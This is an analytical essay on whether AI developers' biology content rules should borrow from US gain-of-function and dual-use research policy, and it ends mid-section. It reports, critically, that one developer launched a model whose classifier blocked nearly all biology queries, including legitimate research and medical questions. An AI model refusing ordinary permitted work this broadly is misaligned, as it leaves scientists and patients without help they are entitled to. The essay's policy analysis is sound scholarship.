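# Should AI Companies Base Their Biology Rules on US Government Research Policy?

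## What do US policies on dangerous biology research require, and whom do they bind?

United States policy on dangerous life-sciences research is a set of federal rules about experiments that could make a disease harder to control or produce knowledge a hostile person might use. The rules developed around government grants, and most of them are funding conditions. They bind universities, institutes and companies that accept federal money, and largely do not apply to laboratories that take none. The newest policy, from July 2026, bars federal agencies from funding "dangerous gain-of-function research".

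AI developers face a related problem. People ask chatbots about viruses, toxins and vaccines, mostly for ordinary reasons, so the company behind a chatbot needs a content rule that covers what the model may answer, what it should refuse and what it should pass to a less capable model. The company can write that rule from scratch, or it can use a borrowed rule, which takes a label, definition, list or justification from a public policy that does not bind the company. Anyone considering a borrowed rule needs to know what the policies contain and how widely they apply, because they apply less widely than their language suggests.

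### Dual use, DURC, PEPP and DGOF

In its *Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern and Pathogens with Enhanced Pandemic Potential*, published in 2024, the United States Government defined dual use research as research with a legitimate purpose whose results could be used for good or harm. This definition is broad. For example, a study of which patients a vaccine fails to protect helps the manufacturer improve the vaccine, but it also shows a hostile reader which people are less protected. The policy did not cover all such research.

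The policy did cover a narrower category, dual-use research of concern (DURC). This is life-sciences research that can reasonably be expected to provide knowledge, products or technologies that someone could misapply, with little or no modification, to pose a significant threat to public health, agriculture, the environment or national security. A project came under DURC oversight only if it passed three tests: it involved a listed agent, it was likely to produce one of nine listed experimental outcomes, and the institution or funder judged that the results met the definition of DURC. Sequencing a listed bacterium to build a diagnostic test would normally fail the second test, but a project that reviewers expected to make the same bacterium resistant to treatment would go on to the third.

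A pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential (PEPP) is an organism, whereas DURC is a kind of work. A PEPP would probably spread widely and uncontrollably among people and make them moderately or severely ill. It must also have come from experiments that raised its transmissibility or virulence (its ability to cause disease), or that disrupted people's existing immunity to it, so that it may pose a significant threat to public health, health systems or national security. The definition excludes pathogens found in nature, so a strain collected from patients in a bad influenza season is not a PEPP, though a laboratory descendant that spreads more easily could be one.

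In July 2026, dangerous gain-of-function research (DGOF) replaced these categories. *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, from the University of Minnesota's infectious-disease centre CIDRAP, defines gain-of-function research in general as work that alters infectious agents or toxins so that they cause more disease, spread better or infect more hosts, with the aim of predicting how viruses evolve and preparing vaccines. The government will no longer fund the part of this research that counts as DGOF, which is work that makes a biological agent more dangerous in one of seven listed ways and could have serious consequences for society. DGOF is not limited to human disease. For example, a project to widen the range of crops that a plant disease infects could well count as DGOF, though it could not have produced a PEPP, which by definition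 threatens people.

### The July 2026 policy

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy approved the new policy on 20 July 2026, and the administration released it on 28 July, in response to an executive order of May 2025. The United States Government (2026) gave it a blunt title, *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*. The seven outcomes, in outline, are:

1. making the harm that an agent does worse (the creation of mirror organisms, hypothetical life forms built from mirror images of natural molecules, counts here);
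2. disrupting a beneficial immune response to the agent, or the effectiveness of immunization against it;
3. making the agent resistant to useful drugs or other interventions, or harder to detect;
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disseminate;
5. changing which hosts or tissues it infects;
6. making a human, animal or plant population more susceptible to it;
7. generating or reconstituting an eradicated or extinct agent.

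Besides an outcome on this list, the definition requires that the research be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences". Much of the definition's scope depends on that phrase. A list of pathogens no longer narrows the definition, since "biological agent" now means biological toxins and practically any microorganism or infectious material that can harm a living thing, spoil food or water, or damage natural resources. The government's examples of serious consequences include a surge of hospital admissions that impairs the health system and trade losses in an important farm commodity. It says they could also include an "information hazard", meaning harm from the spread of knowledge. It sets no numerical threshold for any of these consequences.

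People copying the definition can easily leave out its second half. The University of Notre Dame's *Life Sciences Research*, a page for the university's own researchers, lists the seven outcomes and then states that research cannot receive federal funding if it seeks, achieves or runs a substantial risk of one of them. The page omits the condition about societal consequences, which makes the category much wider than the one in the policy. This probably does little harm at Notre Dame, because the page is a summary and gives a contact address for questions. But if a funded university can omit the condition, a company that borrows the definition can too.

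DGOF has a milder sibling, *potential* DGOF, which covers research that could potentially lead to one of the seven outcomes. The policy also creates a second broad category, international research of concern, with two parts of its own. The consequences for funding differ:

| Category | What falls in it | Federal money |
|---|---|---|
| DGOF | Research that seeks, achieves or runs a substantial risk of one of the seven outcomes, with possible serious consequences for society | Barred |
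| Potential DGOF | Research that could potentially lead to one of the seven outcomes, with the same possible consequences | Allowed after independent review |
| Research involving entities of concern | Any life-sciences research in a country of concern, or by an institution or individual of concern outside the United States | Barred |
| Other risky international research | Research that could reasonably threaten health, safety or security, in a country whose oversight falls short of US standards | Allowed after a risk assessment |

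The third row applies regardless of how dangerous the research is. Even a survey of harmless soil bacteria loses its federal funding if it takes place in a country of concern. That row reflects foreign policy as much as biology, so a company has reason to check which part of the document it is citing.

Most of the text is procedure. For a grant application, the principal investigator (the scientist who leads the project) decides whether the proposed work meets the definition of DGOF or potential DGOF and attests to this decision in writing. If the work may qualify, the investigator and the institution's review entity, a committee of at least five people with life-science expertise and no conflict of interest, write an initial analysis of risks and benefits. A designated official at the institution certifies that the application is accurate. The funding agency then checks the attestations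 and looks for cases that the applicants missed. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a summary from the health department's preparedness office, presents these steps as a sequence in which each party must attest before funding or work may proceed.

If the agency wants to fund a potential DGOF project, it sends the file to a new independent third-party body that reviews projects for the whole government and includes members from clinical medicine, cybersecurity, ethics, law enforcement and other fields. The body receives a full risk-benefit assessment and a risk mitigation plan. The plan must show how the scientists will change the experiment so that no DGOF happens; a plan for doing DGOF safely does not qualify. The body should give its recommendation within 90 days where practicable, and the agency then decides. Each year, the body may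 also randomly audit up to a quarter of negative attestations, in which scientists declare that they have nothing to report.

After the award, the review entity evaluates the project at least once a year. If the work turns out to meet the definition of DGOF, the investigator must stop at once and notify the institution and the agency within 24 hours.

Much of this system still lacked agency guidance in the autumn. Agencies had 120 days from 20 July to issue it. *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a 28 July notice from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest federal funder of biomedical research, kept all projects that NIH had already flagged as potential DGOF on pause until the agency could set its own requirements. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes for researchers, has entries up to 16 November 2026, the day before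 the deadline, and still told institutions to watch for the guidance.

### How a funding condition binds

An agency imposes a funding condition by writing the policy into the terms of a grant, contract or cooperative agreement, which the institution accepts when it accepts the money. According to Harvard Medical School, NIH award notices make continued funding contingent on compliance with the terms and conditions. NIH used such conditions before the DGOF policy. NIH (2026) describes its long-standing guidelines on recombinant and synthetic genetic material as "a term and condition of award", and proposes to apply the broader biosafety policy it has drafted to replace them in the same way.

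The penalties for a breach are mostly financial. Under the 2026 policy, the agency can suspend, withhold or terminate support, and it can bar the recipient from federal life-sciences funding for up to five years. One researcher's violation may count as a violation by the employer, which gives universities a strong motive to police their staff.

The standard award terms also ask every recipient to confirm that compliance is "material" to the government's decisions to pay, as the False Claims Act defines that word. The Act lets the government recover up to three times its losses, plus penalties, from people who obtain federal money through false statements that matter to the payment. Defendants often argue that the false statement would have made no difference, but a university that has signed this clause will find that hard to argue. A false attestation about DGOF can therefore lead to a fraud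 case instead of being treated only as a compliance failure.

All of these sanctions depend on a relationship that the institution chose to enter. A large research university has little real choice, since it could hardly run its biology departments without federal grants. A well-funded private company does not depend on them in the same way.

### Private money

Some of the policy's language has no funding limit in it. The opening section states that research whose risks outweigh its benefits should not go ahead "domestically or abroad in any circumstance". A footnote on the same page concedes that stopping all DGOF research by all US entities would take further action by statute. (An interagency group is to explore rules for privately funded work.)

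The policy partly covers privately funded projects at institutions that receive federal funding. An institution must evaluate all of its life-sciences research against the definitions, whoever pays for it, and must have a way to identify DGOF and potential DGOF among projects with other sponsors. It reports those projects once a year to its main federal life-sciences funder, which treats the information as proprietary where appropriate. The ban on DGOF does not extend to privately funded work. In the government's table, the word "prohibited" appears under the heading "Federal Funding Status", and for privately funded work the policy only "strongly" encourages institutions to plan how to prevent and stop DGOF. The CITI Program, which provides compliance training to universities, also reads the policy as imposing duties of oversight and reporting, but no general prohibition on research that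 the government does not support. A university could in principle host a DGOF project funded by a foundation and report it without breaking any term of its grants, though its main federal life-sciences funder would know about the project.

CITI also found that the policy is inconsistent about which institutions need a review entity. One passage requires one at institutions whose federally funded work has the potential for DGOF, while another requires one at every institution that receives any federal life-sciences funding. Agencies will have to settle which requirement applies in their guidance.

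The policy is advisory for a company that receives no federal life-sciences money. Its definition of "research institution" includes corporations, and those that receive no federal funding but conduct research of the listed kinds are "strongly encouraged" to set up equivalent oversight. The US government warns that failure to do so may affect their future eligibility for federal funding and contracting, which could matter to an AI developer that sells to the government. But the warning applies to institutions that carry out the listed research, and a company whose model answers questions about a virus is not doing research with a biological agent.

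An AI company could become subject to the policy, for instance by taking a federal grant for a laboratory project. It would then have to submit the same attestations and reports as any other recipient. These would cover its research but not the answers its chatbot gives to the public.

### Law that binds everyone

The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens*, written for members of Congress before the 2026 policy, describes a patchwork of requirements and guidance, some of which apply only to certain listed agents and some only to federally funded research. Two parts of American law work quite differently from the terms of a grant.

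One set of rules covers select agents, the pathogens and toxins that could pose a severe threat to public, animal or plant health. The Department of Health and Human Services and the Department of Agriculture control who may possess, use or transfer them, under regulations that have the force of law. A private firm that has never received a federal grant must register before it can hold a select agent, just as a university must. The regulations govern physical material, and the 2026 policy does not change them.

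The government itself was an early borrower of the select agent list. When officials drew up the 2024 funding policy, they included the whole list among the agents in its DURC category. In a footnote, the United States Government denied that this implied "any regulatory link" between the two programmes. The policy therefore rested on grant terms and did not take on the legal force that the list has under regulation.

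The other is criminal law, which applies regardless of funding. Section 175 of Title 18, the federal criminal code, makes it a crime to knowingly develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or possess a biological agent or toxin for use as a weapon, or to help a foreign state or an organisation do so. The maximum sentence is life imprisonment. The offence depends on a person's knowledge and purpose, whereas DGOF depends on what an experiment is likely to produce. A well-meaning virologist can therefore run a DGOF project without committing this crime, while a person who cultures an unmodified natural pathogen as a weapon commits it even though no gain of function is involved. The 2026 policy takes its definition of "biological agent" from the same chapter of the code.

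### Computational research and AI

A short passage on *in silico* research (research done on a computer) comes closest to addressing AI in the 2026 policy. It distinguishes designing a biological agent from making one. The policy applies if a proposal includes plans to create or modify an agent in a way that would count as DGOF or potential DGOF, even if the idea came from computational work. Purely computational work is not prohibited unless it involves an entity of concern. The United States Government states that the work not prohibited includes developing models and software, and even using them "to design novel forms of biological agents".

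On its face, this generous exemption lets a federally funded group build and run a model that designs new biological agents, as long as nobody proposes to make those agents and no entity of concern takes part. The 2024 policy did not prohibit this work either, but it encouraged institutions, whatever their source of funds, to oversee computational work that could lead to models directly enabling the design of a PEPP or a novel agent or toxin, and it explicitly mentioned artificial intelligence. The 2026 text contains no such recommendation.

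Under the policy, the Office of Science and Technology Policy will convene an interagency group to monitor advances where biology and artificial intelligence meet. The policy does not state that the group can approve or stop anything. It also sets no deadline for the group, although it sets deadlines for the independent review body, the agency guidance and the list of entities of concern. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) describes the group as a new oversight body that will review how the technology develops and how people use it, which is a larger role than the policy gives it.

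Neither these documents nor any other federal research policy specifies what an AI company's chatbot may say. The funding policy applies to research with biological agents at institutions that take federal money, and it exempts almost all purely computational work. The select agent regulations apply to materials. The weapons statute could in principle reach a person who knowingly helps a weapons programme, but it does not list questions that a model should decline. Export controls can restrict technical information as well as goods, but they were not written as a guide to conversation with the public. A developer with no laboratory and no federal life-sciences money could comply with the July 2026 policy whether its model discussed every published gain-of-function experiment or refused to discuss any of them.

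## What do AI developers actually take from these policies?

AI developers take little from these policies that an outsider could check. The clearest case is from June 2026, when OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published a plan with a footnote adopting the federal definition of dangerous gain-of-function research. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, has blocked far more biology than that definition covers, but its usage rules and its announcements about the blocks don't mention any federal research policy.

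A developer could borrow from the government in five ways:

- It could use the label, for instance by calling a request "dual-use research of concern" without applying the three tests behind that phrase.
- It could adopt a definition, and refuse to help with whatever the government counts as DGOF.
- It could copy a list of agents, and treat questions about select agents more strictly than questions about other organisms.
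- It could ask for an institutional credential, and give fuller answers to organisations that have biosafety oversight.
- It could appeal to government authority, citing a federal agency or report as a reason for having a rule at all.

A definition or a list constrains the company somewhat, because a user who is refused can look it up and argue that the request falls outside it. A label or an appeal to authority leaves the company free to decide what to refuse. When the company relies on a credential, it leaves part of the judgment to the institution that employs the user.

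### Anthropic's rules on biology

The weapons section of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids all users of the company's products to modify, design or test biological or chemical agents in order to adjust or optimise their lethality, transmissibility, virulence, persistence in the environment, or resistance to detection or medical countermeasures. Most of these properties also appear among the seven outcomes in the federal definition of DGOF. The overlap doesn't prove that Anthropic copied the definition, since a microbiologist asked how to make a pathogen more dangerous would probably produce a similar list.

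The two texts also differ in ways that would matter to a user. Anthropic's clause covers chemical agents, which the federal policy does not (apart from toxins). It leaves out changes to which hosts an agent can infect, the re-creation of extinct agents, and the federal condition about serious consequences for society. Read literally, the word "adjust" would also forbid a scientist from weakening a virus to make a live vaccine, since that adjusts its virulence. Anthropic presumably doesn't intend this, because the clause appears under a heading about weapons. The federal definition avoids the problem by counting only changes that make an agent more dangerous.

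In practice, what a Claude model answers depends less on the Usage Policy than on classifiers. These are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that fall under a content rule. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched Claude Fable 5, a publicly available model, with almost all biology queries blocked. Blocked requests went to Opus 5, a model with less biological capability, as a "fallback". Anthropic expected this to frustrate legitimate users but went ahead because refining the classifier first would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

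In August 2026, Anthropic replaced the classifier with a narrower one. Staff rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the rules that separate blocked from allowed content, and described benign uses in detail so that the classifier would allow them. They asked internal and external experts for comments, produced new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. In the company's own testing, the change cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%.

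That figure is hard to interpret because it measures improvement from a starting point at which nearly everything was blocked, and it doesn't show how many harmless requests the classifier still catches. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* applied the same 85% to a narrower group of requests, benign ones about elementary biology and medicine. The change has probably helped patients a good deal with questions about lab results, but it has helped working biologists much less because requests about research and development in the life sciences still go to a less capable model.

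Anthropic names virology, toxicology and molecular design as examples of what remains blocked. These are fields of study, whereas the federal policies sort research by what an experiment is likely to produce. A toxicologist checking whether a new drug damages the liver and a chemist designing a molecule to slow a tumour both work in blocked fields, though neither project would normally count as DURC or DGOF.

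Anthropic calls these requests "dual-use", meaning that the capability could serve good or harmful ends and that the line between them is not always easy to draw. The 2024 federal policy began with a similarly broad idea and then narrowed it to DURC, but Anthropic's public account keeps the broad version. Anthropic says caution is needed because sophisticated hostile users can disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research. Its example of the overlap between good and harmful work is the blood pressure drug captopril, which scientists developed after isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A classifier has to judge a request from the conversation alone, without the protocol and statement of purpose that a university committee can ask a scientist to provide.

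Anthropic describes the classifier's constitution in the August post but doesn't publish the text. The constitution could therefore include a federal list of agents or a federal definition without the public knowing. If so, users who think a refusal is wrong have no published rule to point to.

### Anthropic's appeals to government

Anthropic does cite the government in that post, but for a different purpose. It uses the US Intelligence Community's 2026 Annual Threat Assessment as evidence that capable hostile actors exist, that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes, and that advances in biotechnology could produce new threats. This evidence supports having some rule on biology, but it doesn't help decide whether the rule should cover molecular design, because the assessment covers foreign weapons programmes, not which laboratory questions are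 safe.

A company has good reason to want outside support even for the general claim. Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab* reports that when Anthropic said in September that it had found cases where its systems could have been used towards biological weapons, the claim met some scepticism. The article also reports that the company has built a laboratory for physical experiments in the San Francisco Bay Area. The July 2026 policy's advice to privately funded institutions could become relevant to that laboratory, depending on the research it does.

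Anthropic invoked the government more strongly with its next model, which it released in two versions in September 2026. Fable 5.1 is for general use, and Mythos 5.1, which has more permissive safeguards, is for vetted users. Life scientists get Mythos 5.1 through the Life Sciences Verification Program, a trusted access programme (one that places fewer restrictions on vetted users or institutions than on the public). Anthropic describes the programme as "developed in partnership with the US government" and says it also worked with the government to enrol the first participants. Access began with a set of US organisations, and Anthropic said it was coordinating with the government to extend access in the US and abroad.

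Anthropic doesn't specify what the partnership involves. Its announcement doesn't include the name of any agency or policy, or the credentials a laboratory needs. Federal officials may have chosen the participants or written the criteria, or they may only have not objected to a plan the company had already drawn up. The programme's degree of public authority depends on which of these happened.

Part of the explanation may be that the government had legal power over the models. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, a product page for a later version, carries an earlier notice that export controls on Mythos 5 had been lifted and that the company had restored access for some US organisations after government approval. Export controls are binding law, so a company that obeys them isn't choosing to borrow government policy. Anthropic may have started with US organisations more because of the export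 controls and approval process than because of any view about biosafety. By November 2026 the company was offering Mythos 5.2 to vetted life scientists through the same verification programme.

### OpenAI's footnote

OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) is an action plan for giving trusted institutions access to advanced models so that they can develop medical countermeasures, detect outbreaks earlier and prepare for emergencies. A footnote in a passage on early-warning systems excludes designing, planning, optimising, conducting or troubleshooting DGOF from the approved uses. The footnote defines DGOF by reference to Executive Order 14292, the May 2025 order that led to the July 2026 policy, "or any successor U.S. government framework".

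OpenAI names a federal definition, adopts it unchanged and uses it to limit what its customers may do. Because the wording also covers a successor, the limit changes whenever the government changes the definition. The July 2026 policy came out within two months of the plan and presumably now supplies the definition, without OpenAI having to rewrite anything.

The federal ban covers only government funding, but OpenAI's footnote makes no exception for privately funded work. Scientists on a privately funded DGOF project could not use OpenAI's biodefense access to troubleshoot the experiment, even if the project complied with the terms of their university's federal grants.

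It is less clear how the borrowed definition applies to computer work. If a customer asks the model to plan a laboratory experiment that would count as DGOF, the request plainly falls outside the approved uses. But if the customer wants to design a new biological agent on a computer and has no plan to make it, a literal reading of the definition may not exclude the request, because the July 2026 policy exempts nearly all such work. OpenAI could still refuse on other grounds, but the definition it cites was written to control experiments and money, so it would give little support for refusing.

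The footnote also applies only to approved users of a biodefense programme, so it doesn't govern what ChatGPT tells the public about viruses. It appears in a plan, which is a weaker commitment than a contract.

OpenAI also uses the phrase "gain of function" in an unrelated sense. The *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model built for life-sciences research, describes a test in which the model sees five similar proteins and must pick out the one that binds to a given target, which OpenAI calls a "gain of function" variant. Finding a protein that binds well is a routine early step in drug design and does not require federal review. Both documents date from June 2026, yet the phrase means a prohibited kind of research in one and an ordinary laboratory success in the other. Companies therefore have good reason to cite the definition whenever they use the label.

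### What institutions must show to get access

OpenAI relies more heavily on institutional credentials. Under an earlier scheme, described in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, it considered only selected institutions that already had service agreements with it. It reviewed their governance, biosafety and security controls, and intended work. Approved institutions received more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, but OpenAI still blocked content associated with weapons or other acute risks. The description names no federal policy and doesn't explain what counts as an adequate biosafety control.

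The newer terms are more detailed. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires an organisation to prove its identity and show a research purpose that fits its institutional mission. The terms cover insider risk at length, including channels for reporting misconduct, periodic reviews of who has access, background checks where appropriate, and a named person who watches for insider threats. The organisation must also notify OpenAI within 24 hours of any suspected misuse or unauthorised access. The July 2026 policy also gives scientists 24 hours to report DGOF, but this is probably a coincidence, as short notice periods are common in security contracts.

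Neither the application requirements nor the list of approved uses in those terms mentions a federal research policy. But the terms limit use to "institutionally authorized" research, so federal policy still has an indirect effect. A university that takes federal life-sciences money has to include the federal review in its own approval process, so it could not properly authorise a federally funded DGOF project. At a start-up that takes no such money, authorisation might mean only that a manager agreed. OpenAI applies the same wording to both, although the amount of scrutiny could be very different.

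The credential matters most for GPT-Rosalind-5.5. OpenAI trained this model not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, and runs it without the automated monitors that block potentially unsafe answers in real time on its widely available flagship models. The model still refuses malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone build a biological weapon. Beyond that, the main safeguard is restricting who gets access. Applicants must show that they do legitimate research with public benefit and have strong governance and safety oversight and enterprise-grade security. Those outside government also go through business verification and compliance screening. Selected government bodies have a separate route for biodefense and public health work.

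Like federal oversight, the card makes an institution answerable for its scientists, but it doesn't require what the federal system produces, such as a review entity with the required expertise or a signed attestation that a project is not DGOF. A developer that wanted to use federal oversight as a checkable credential could ask for these. Many universities could supply them with little extra work, while a small company without federal grants would have to set up a review system first.

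Federal reviewers assess each project and reassess it at least once a year. OpenAI first reviews the organisation and its proposed use, then monitors for activity that doesn't fit the approved purpose. A respected institute with one reckless project could pass OpenAI's initial checks, so catching that project would depend largely on how good the monitoring is.

### The Frontier Model Forum and other developers

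The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. Its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) sorts safeguards by what they do. Developers can limit a model's knowledge, for example by removing pathogen engineering protocols from its training data. They can train it to refuse dangerous requests, detect and block dangerous exchanges, or control who has access. They can also support defences elsewhere, such as the screening of orders by DNA synthesis companies.

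The taxonomy classifies tools. It notes that a classifier could screen for "concerning dual-use research", a phrase close to the federal label, but it cites no US research policy and offers no test for what makes dual-use research concerning. A company that followed it faithfully would still have to decide which questions about influenza to block.

One tool in the taxonomy does rely on a government list, but it is a list of countries. Some member companies screen users against international sanctions, though the Frontier Model Forum warns that sanctions lists often match the actual threats imperfectly. Unlike research policy, sanctions are law, so companies may have no choice about applying them. Practice has also changed quickly. In July 2025 the forum still classed identity checks on users as experimental or proposed, but less than a year later OpenAI was relying on vetted access as the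 primary safeguard for GPT-Rosalind-5.5.

The forum describes its members' methods collectively, so its taxonomy doesn't show whether Google DeepMind or Meta cites a federal policy in its own content rules. It is also unclear whether xAI, the developer of Grok, does so.

### Researchers who adapted the federal categories

Deliberate borrowing is easier to find in academic work. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (2025), Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues took the categories of risky research in the 2024 federal policy and asked what an AI model would have to do to contribute to each one. For example, the policy covered research that makes a pathogen spread more easily, so the corresponding AI capability is predicting or generating variants that do. Developers would then test for the capability, deciding in advance what score is unacceptable and how to respond to it,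 such as by restricting who may use the model.

The researchers kept the parts of the policy that suited AI and dropped others. They recommended against building tests around lists of pathogens because modern biotechnology can combine parts of different organisms and a list can create false confidence about whatever it omits, though they accepted that lists give clear boundaries and work well for controlling access to whole organisms. Like the 2024 policy in its highest-priority category, they put pandemics first, but they widened the concern from human disease to comparable events in animals, plants and the environment.

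Pannu and colleagues do more than copy a phrase, because they give a reason for each part they keep or change. A critic can dispute the argument about lists without disputing the government's authority. But the scheme is designed for testing models before release and would need more work to serve as a content rule. Developers could learn from a test that a model can design more transmissible variants and still not know whether it should explain to a student how influenza spreads between ferrets.

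Pannu and colleagues also quote the passage that comes closest to listing agents in either company's published material. An earlier version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's system for rating dangerous capabilities, set its critical threshold partly by whether a model could complete the engineering or synthesis of a "regulated or novel" threat without human help. The word "regulated" implies that some authority keeps a list, but the passage doesn't identify which one. None of the Anthropic and OpenAI documents on usage and access described above names the select agent list.

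In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to training data rather than model capabilities, and proposed five Biosecurity Data Levels. Level 0 covers the vast majority of biological data and carries no restrictions. Level 1 covers the sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms with complex cells, including animals and plants). Level 2 covers data from which a model could learn properties such as host range in viruses likely to cause animal pandemics. Level 3 covers data on transmissibility, virulence and resistance to treatment in viruses likely to infect people. Level 4 covers data on variants with enhanced properties from virus families likely to cause human pandemics.

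Some evidence supports the approach. When developers left certain viral data out of training for ESM3, a protein model, and Evo 2, a genome model, the models did worse on tasks involving viruses. Some of the same researchers later trained Evo 2 further on viruses that infect humans, and it became better at predicting variants of the COVID-19 virus that escape immunity. Bloomfield and colleagues treat the exact tiers as hypotheses. Some models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone, and if that ability generalises, data now in a low tier could prove as useful as data in a high one.

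The name echoes the biosafety levels that laboratories use for physical containment, but the researchers state that the two systems are otherwise unrelated. A data set at level 3 doesn't correspond to experiments in a level 3 laboratory. They say so because readers could easily assume otherwise, and a company that borrows a familiar label for a content rule would have to give the same warning. Pannu and Bloomfield worked on both papers, so the two schemes are best read as one line of research. Neither scheme appears in the Anthropic and OpenAI documents on biology discussed here.

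### Forms of borrowing by developer and body

| Developer or body | Form of borrowing | Government source named | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Usage Policy | None explicit; some properties overlap with the DGOF outcomes | None | Current in November 2026 |
| Anthropic, Fable 5 safeguards | Government authority | 2026 Annual Threat Assessment | August 2026 |
| Anthropic, Life Sciences Verification Program | Government authority; vetting against unspecified credentials | "US government", with no policy named | September 2026 |
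| OpenAI, biodefense plan | Definition | Executive Order 14292 or any successor | June 2026 |
| OpenAI, special access programme | Institutional credential | None | Undated |
| OpenAI, trusted access for biology | Institutional credential | None in the application requirements or approved uses | Current in September 2026 |
| OpenAI, GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | Institutional credential | None | June 2026 |
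| Frontier Model Forum | A phrase close to the label | No US research policy | July 2025 |
| Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Pannu and colleagues | Label and categories, adapted to AI capabilities | 2024 policy on DURC and PEPP | 2025 |
| Bloomfield and colleagues | Label, with tier names that echo laboratory biosafety levels | Biosafety levels, for the name only | 2026 |

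## Can a private rule gain legitimacy from a public one?

A company that cites a federal research policy can gain some legitimacy from it, but not the government's authority. That authority comes from the terms of grants, which someone asking a chatbot about a virus hasn't accepted. The company can still point to the judgment of the people who wrote the policy, and to a text that anyone can look up. How much legitimacy this adds depends on how officials arrived at the policy and whether the company follows it.

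### Accepting a rule and having reason to accept it

*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) distinguishes two senses of legitimacy. An institution is legitimate in the sociological sense when people widely believe that it has the right to rule, and in the normative sense when it has that right. Ruling here includes issuing rules and attaching costs to disobedience, so a company that suspends accounts for breaking its content rules is ruling in a small way. Whether people accept a rule can depend on something other than how well justified it is. Most users might accept a clumsy content rule because they never run into it, while a careful one could infuriate the biologists it inconveniences.

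*Managing Legitimacy* (Suchman, 1995) divides legitimacy into three forms according to why an audience grants it. Pragmatic legitimacy rests on the audience's self-interest, moral legitimacy on its approval, and cognitive legitimacy on its sense that the arrangement is natural and needs no defence. OpenAI's exclusion of DGOF from its biodefense programme could earn any of these. A university's compliance office might welcome a definition that its staff already have to apply. A biosecurity specialist might approve because she thinks nobody should do these experiments, whoever funds them. Other customers might not question the exclusion, because they expect any AI company to refuse to help with "gain-of-function" work.

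Julia Black reports in *Constructing and contesting legitimacy and accountability in polycentric regulatory regimes* that acceptance out of self-interest is the least durable and taken-for-granted acceptance the most. A company probably can't count on taken-for-granted acceptance here, because officials replaced the federal categories in July 2026 and few people outside the field have had time to get used to the new category.

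A company could also benefit from borrowing a government rule that doesn't work. Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* that organisations adopt practices society regards as proper, and that this improves their legitimacy and chances of survival whether or not the practices are effective. Using an accepted technique, they wrote, "displays responsibility and avoids claims of negligence". They also expected a gap to open between an organisation's formal structure and its daily work. At an AI company, that gap would be between the published rule and what the classifier blocks. It could open without anyone being dishonest, because one team writes the usage terms, another trains the classifier, and outsiders can read only the terms.

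### What would make a company's rule worth accepting

The political scientist Fritz Scharpf divided democratic legitimacy into input legitimacy, which comes from people taking part in a decision, and output legitimacy, which comes from how well the decision serves them.

A company that borrows a federal definition gains a little input legitimacy, because Americans have some say over federal policy through elections and almost none over an AI company's content rules. Borrowing the definition gives no added say to a user in Brazil. Output legitimacy, which depends on whether a rule works, doesn't carry over without fresh evidence, because the definition serves a different purpose in a chatbot. A funding ban stops experiments, whereas a content rule withholds explanations and advice. The content rule could fail even if the ban succeeds, for instance if the model refuses to repeat information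 found in standard virology textbooks.

Buchanan and Keohane offer a fuller standard. They wrote about bodies such as the World Trade Organization (WTO), which issue rules without a state's power of coercion or a world electorate behind them, and Keohane later adapted the standard to places that lack both strong government and genuine democratic publics. An AI company is a looser fit, since it answers to investors and no group of states set it up. But it makes rules for people in many countries who can't vote its managers out, so much of the standard still applies. It has three substantive criteria:

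- **Minimal moral acceptability.** The institution must not persist in serious injustice, above all in violating basic human rights. A rule on virology questions will rarely fail this.
- **Comparative benefit.** It must provide benefits that people couldn't otherwise get, and its legitimacy comes into doubt if a feasible alternative would do significantly better. Anthropic's near-total block on biology in Fable 5 looks bad on this criterion until one counts the cost of the alternative, a delayed release.
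- **Institutional integrity.** There must be no egregious gap between what the institution claims to do and what it does. A company that announces it follows the federal definition and then blocks far more has a problem that it wouldn't have had if it had announced nothing.

For Buchanan and Keohane, an institution has a stronger claim to legitimacy the more of these criteria it meets. Because outsiders often can't tell whether it meets them, they want institutions to justify controversial rules in public, release the information that critics need, and let critics challenge the standards themselves. If an institution refuses, outsiders may take that as a sign that it falls short. They suggest, for example, adapting "notice and comment", the procedure in which an agency publishes a proposed rule and takes public comments before finalising it.

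By that measure, Anthropic's revision of its classifier in August was a partial success, because staff consulted outside experts but kept the resulting rules private. There is a reasonable argument for secrecy, since a hostile user could exploit a detailed account of what a classifier looks for, and Buchanan and Keohane's presumption of transparency is strong but rebuttable. But that argument supports hiding detection methods more than hiding the categories of blocked requests. A company can disclose that it blocks help with widening a pathogen's host range without disclosing how it detects such requests. Borrowing a federal definition would at least make a category public, but the company would still need to explain why a chatbot should use it.

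### Audiences that disagree

A biology rule has several audiences that want different things. Bernstein (2011), in *Legitimacy in intergovernmental and non-state global governance*, argued that what counts as legitimate depends on the communities that must accept an institution's authority and on wider social norms. Black considers the case where those communities conflict, so that a regulator loses one community's acceptance by satisfying another.

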